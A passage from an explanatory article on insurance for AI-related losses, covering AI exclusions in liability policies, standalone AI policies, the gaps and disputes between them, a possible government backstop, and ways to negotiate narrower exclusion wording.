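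| Cowbell, from January 2027 | An "AI Incident" causes a loss or a claim | None announced |

Cowbell will sell its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means state regulators don't approve the wording in advance. If a non-admitted insurer fails, the state funds that normally pay a bankrupt insurer's claims usually won't pay its claims. A firm that replaces part of a standard general liability policy this way gives up some protection even if the new wording matches the old.

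PYMNTS names Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as other sellers. Across the market, it reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Many small firms could therefore afford cover, at least with modest limits. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told S&P Global that the company can quote a price within an hour, but he also called the market a niche.

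### Losses that fit neither policy

The main difficulty is that an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" AI can apply even when AI was merely present, while an AI policy generally pays only when the AI did something wrong. If an accountant used AI only for a covering email, her E&O insurer may refuse the claim under the exclusion, and an AI insurer could also refuse it because the AI made no mistake.

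Differing definitions of AI can leave a similar gap. Berkley's exclusion applies to almost any software that infers an output, while Testudo covers generative AI. A lender with both policies would probably have no cover if its credit-scoring model, which generates no content, cost a client money.

Armilla, Testudo and Cowbell don't mention shareholder suits in their announcements, so a company with Berkley's exclusion in its D&O policy can't assume that an AI policy would replace the cover it lost. Cowbell doesn't list defamation either, though it says its list is incomplete.

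Some policies also cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Hunton, which doesn't name the insurers. Suppose a clinic declares its AI scribe and the vendor later switches to a newer model, perhaps without the clinic knowing. If the scribe then records an allergy the patient doesn't have, the insurer can argue that the clinic never declared the model that made the mistake.

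Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, so a literal reading would leave a chatbot's owner with almost no cover. But Munich Re lists black-box software that screens job applicants as an example of what it insures, so buyers who know to look for this exclusion can avoid it.

A firm's insurance application can also put its cover at risk. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the policyholder lawyer David Halbreich, discusses how an insurer can treat a firm's statements about its AI controls as binding promises. A firm might tell its AI insurer that a manager approves every payment above $10,000. If the manager goes on holiday and the firm's AI agent pays $80,000 to a fraudster, the missing approval may be both the event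 the policy covers and the insurer's reason for refusing to pay.

### Scarce capacity and calls for government support

Studer says there is too little insurance capacity for "every aspect" of the risks created by the money invested in AI. The shortage is worst for AI developers. Lewin-Smith told Hindustan Times that the largest ones would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Hunton reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

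A large company that only uses AI can run short too. If a bank had $200 million of liability cover, all subject to a new AI exclusion, buying the maximum from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo would replace $84.25 million of it, provided all three policies covered the same loss. The other $115.75 million would have no cover unless more insurers joined in. The limits are high enough for a small business, such as a roofer who wants $2 million.

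Large companies can also use a captive, an insurance company they own. Fenwick suggests having the captive pay when ordinary insurers refuse a claim because of an AI exclusion. This spreads the cost of a loss over several years, but most of the money still comes from the company and its subsidiaries.

Some industry officials have called for the US government to provide a liability backstop, Hindustan Times reports. The United States has one for terrorism. Insurers excluded terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer the cover again for most kinds of business policy, in return for federal help with very large losses. An insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums from those policies. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, and can later recover money through a surcharge on premiums.

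Suppose an insurer with $5 billion in such premiums faced $10 billion of claims after one AI model failed at thousands of firms. Under the same terms, it would pay a $1 billion deductible and 20% of the remaining $9 billion, for a total of $2.8 billion. The government would pay the other $7.2 billion, and policyholders would receive all they were owed. Firms would have far more cover than the $100,000 sublimits for widespread events provide, because the insurer could offer its full limits and still survive.

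The duty to offer cover would matter more to most firms than the federal money. That duty would give them a right to buy back what an exclusion removed, including cover for isolated mistakes that insurers could afford without federal help. But the terrorism scheme leaves out professional liability, so copying it exactly would not help accountants and physicians, whose policies have some of the broadest AI exclusions.

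A government backstop, however, would make taxpayers bear part of a risk that AI companies create, which could weaken the pressure on those companies to make safer products. The government would also have to decide when an AI catastrophe had occurred, which is harder when damage builds up gradually, as with eight months of subtly wrong tax advice, than after a single event such as a bombing.

### How to narrow a broad clause

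A firm that can keep its cover in the original policy does not need a replacement. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) advises policyholders to ask the insurer to delete an AI exclusion or, failing that, to replace "in any way involving" with "for". Jones Day (2026) suggests negotiating the definitions of "AI", "generative AI" and "use". The definition of "use" is easy to overlook, but limiting it to work delivered to a client would spare a firm arguments about its marketing.

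Three claims involving a hypothetical accountancy firm illustrate the effects of each change. The firm's E&O policy excludes claims "in any way involving" its use of AI.

- In the email claim, an accountant makes an arithmetic error by hand and a chatbot writes the covering email.
- In the tax rule claim, a chatbot invents a tax rule and the accountant checks its work but misses the mistake.
- In the expenses claim, older software that learned from past accounts but creates no content puts a client's expenses in the wrong category, and nobody checks.

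| Change to the exclusion | Email | Tax rule | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Delete it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Apply it only to claims "for" errors by AI | Covered | Disputed | Probably not covered |
| Limit it to generative AI | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Limit it to AI products the firm sells | Covered | Covered | Covered |
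| Add a carve-back for work a person checked | Covered | Covered, if the firm can prove the check | Not covered |
| Replace it with a $250,000 sublimit for AI claims | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 |

Deleting the exclusion restores silent cover, but also the old uncertainty about how cyber, data and professional services exclusions apply. The insurer gives up its protection against many related losses, so it may ask for a higher premium or more information about the firm's AI.

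Changing the lead-in wording to "for" removes the most unreasonable refusals, such as the one over the email. It also brings back the unbundling problem, because in the tax rule claim the firm and its insurer have to decide whether the client is suing over the AI's error or the accountant's. The firm would still prefer a dispute to a certain refusal, but Marsh can't expect this change to reduce both gaps and disputes.

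Limiting an exclusion to generative AI protects firms that rely on older software for scoring and forecasting, but that protection will shrink each year if suppliers rebuild those tools on language models. A Verisk spokeswoman told Hindustan Times that the company is also considering additional optional exclusions for other AI risks, including agents. A firm may therefore have to negotiate again at its next renewal.

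Limiting the exclusion to the firm's own AI products works very well for an accountancy firm that sells none, but is close to useless for a software company. It also leaves the insurer exposed to many claims at once if thousands of accountants rely on the same faulty chatbot. An insurer that introduced the exclusion to avoid such accumulated losses has little reason to accept the narrower version.

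The carve-back for checked work rewards careful firms, unlike most AI exclusions now in use. In return, the firm has to keep records that prove somebody checked. The accountant's memory of having read the draft wouldn't be enough. The firm and its insurer could also disagree about what counts as checking, for example if she spent 40 seconds on a 60-page document.

A sublimit gives every claim some cover, which is often enough for a small dispute, but if the client with the wrong tax rule loses $2 million, the firm has to pay $1.75 million itself. If the sublimit keeps the words "in any way involving", it also caps cover for the email claim, which had nothing to do with an AI error. A firm that accepts a sublimit should therefore still ask the insurer to replace those words with "for".

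### Who can get the better wording

Insurance Journal suggests that policyholders may have the most influence over how far the exclusions spread, through what they buy and what they demand at renewal. Marsh is trying to use that influence. Studer wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, according to Hindustan Times.

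Marsh's threat has some force because of its size. It depends on rival insurers taking the clients without an exclusion, which looks realistic while most policies don't mention AI. If reinsurers began to exclude AI, the rivals might be unable to offer better terms. Studer also left room for compromise, accepting in the letter that agents and autonomous decisions create some "genuinely novel exposures".

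Insurers may also narrow their AI exclusions without a threat, since they did so with their first exclusions for other new risks, according to Bloomberg Government. Stewarts finds that exclusions broad enough to affect a victim like Hugging Face are not yet widespread in cyber policies, where brokers are likely to resist them.

A small contractor is in a weaker position than a bank. It often buys a standard policy on forms the insurer has filed with the state, which the underwriter can't easily rewrite for one customer paying $3,000 a year. The contractor can ask the insurer to leave off the endorsement or replace CG 40 47 with the narrower CG 40 48, or it can go to another insurer. The number of insurers that still offer a policy without the exclusion therefore matters more to it than advice about lead-in wording.

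### One loss and two insurers

Firms that can't get rid of an exclusion may end up with two policies that are meant to fit together. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes one such arrangement, in which Chaucer provides up to $10 million for break-ins, outages and failures of technology services, and Armilla provides $25 million or more for AI liability. A ransomware attack clearly falls under Chaucer's policy, but if a software company's AI service gives a customer bad advice, the result could be a technology services claim, an AI claim or both.

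Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan say some insurers struggle to define where their E&O cover ends and other policies begin. Chubb also expects disputes over which policy should pay. A hypothetical case shows how much money can be at stake.

A consultancy has a $10 million E&O policy that excludes claims "arising out of" AI, and a separate $5 million policy for losses caused by errors in AI output. An AI tool invents sales figures for a client's market study. A partner notices they look odd, means to check them, and forgets. The client builds a factory it doesn't need and wins $7 million from the consultancy.

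The E&O insurer says the claim arose out of AI, because there would have been no loss without the invented figures. The AI insurer says the partner caused the loss by sending out figures she already doubted. Both arguments have some merit. For simplicity, the table leaves out deductibles and legal costs.

| Result | E&O insurer pays | AI insurer pays | Consultancy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the E&O policy covers the loss | $7 million | $0 | $0 |
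| Only the AI policy covers it | $0 | $5 million | $2 million |
| Both cover it, and the AI policy pays first | $2 million | $5 million | $0 |
| The insurers agree that AI caused 40% | $4.2 million | $2.8 million | $0 |
| Neither covers it | $0 | $0 | $7 million |

Without an AI exclusion, the E&O policy alone would have covered the full $7 million. The consultancy now has $15 million of insurance in total and could still receive nothing, because a broad exclusion and a narrow AI policy can both be enforced as written. The two disputes might also go to different judges or arbitrators, who could reach different conclusions about the partner.

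Halbreich describes a similar gap after company mergers. One D&O policy covers what directors did before the deal and another covers what they did afterwards. When a lawsuit alleges misconduct in both periods, each policy may exclude it because part of the misconduct falls in the period the other covers. Halbreich recommends reading both policies together before buying them and getting one insurer to agree expressly to cover such claims.

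The consultancy could do the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the E&O exclusion applies to the loss and, if it does, a 70% chance that the AI insurer has to pay. With no AI policy, the consultancy's expected share of the $7 million is $3.5 million. The $5 million AI policy halves that to $1.75 million. Doubling its limit to $10 million would reduce the expected share to $1.05 million.

Better wording would reduce the consultancy's expected share of the loss by about as much as the higher limit would. If the $5 million policy paid whenever the E&O insurer successfully relied on its AI exclusion, that share would be $1 million. With both the better wording and the higher limit, it would be zero. Insurers call cover worded this way difference-in-conditions cover, and Fenwick recommends it, though usually through a captive. An outside insurer would be covering losses that another company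 had excluded, so it would want to read the exclusion and charge for the added risk.

None of this helps with delay. If the client had offered to settle for $7 million within 60 days, the consultancy would have needed the money long before anyone decided which insurer was right. The two insurers could agree to pay half each and argue afterwards. The consultancy would do best to ask for that before the policies start, because after a $7 million loss each insurer is better off waiting for the other to pay.
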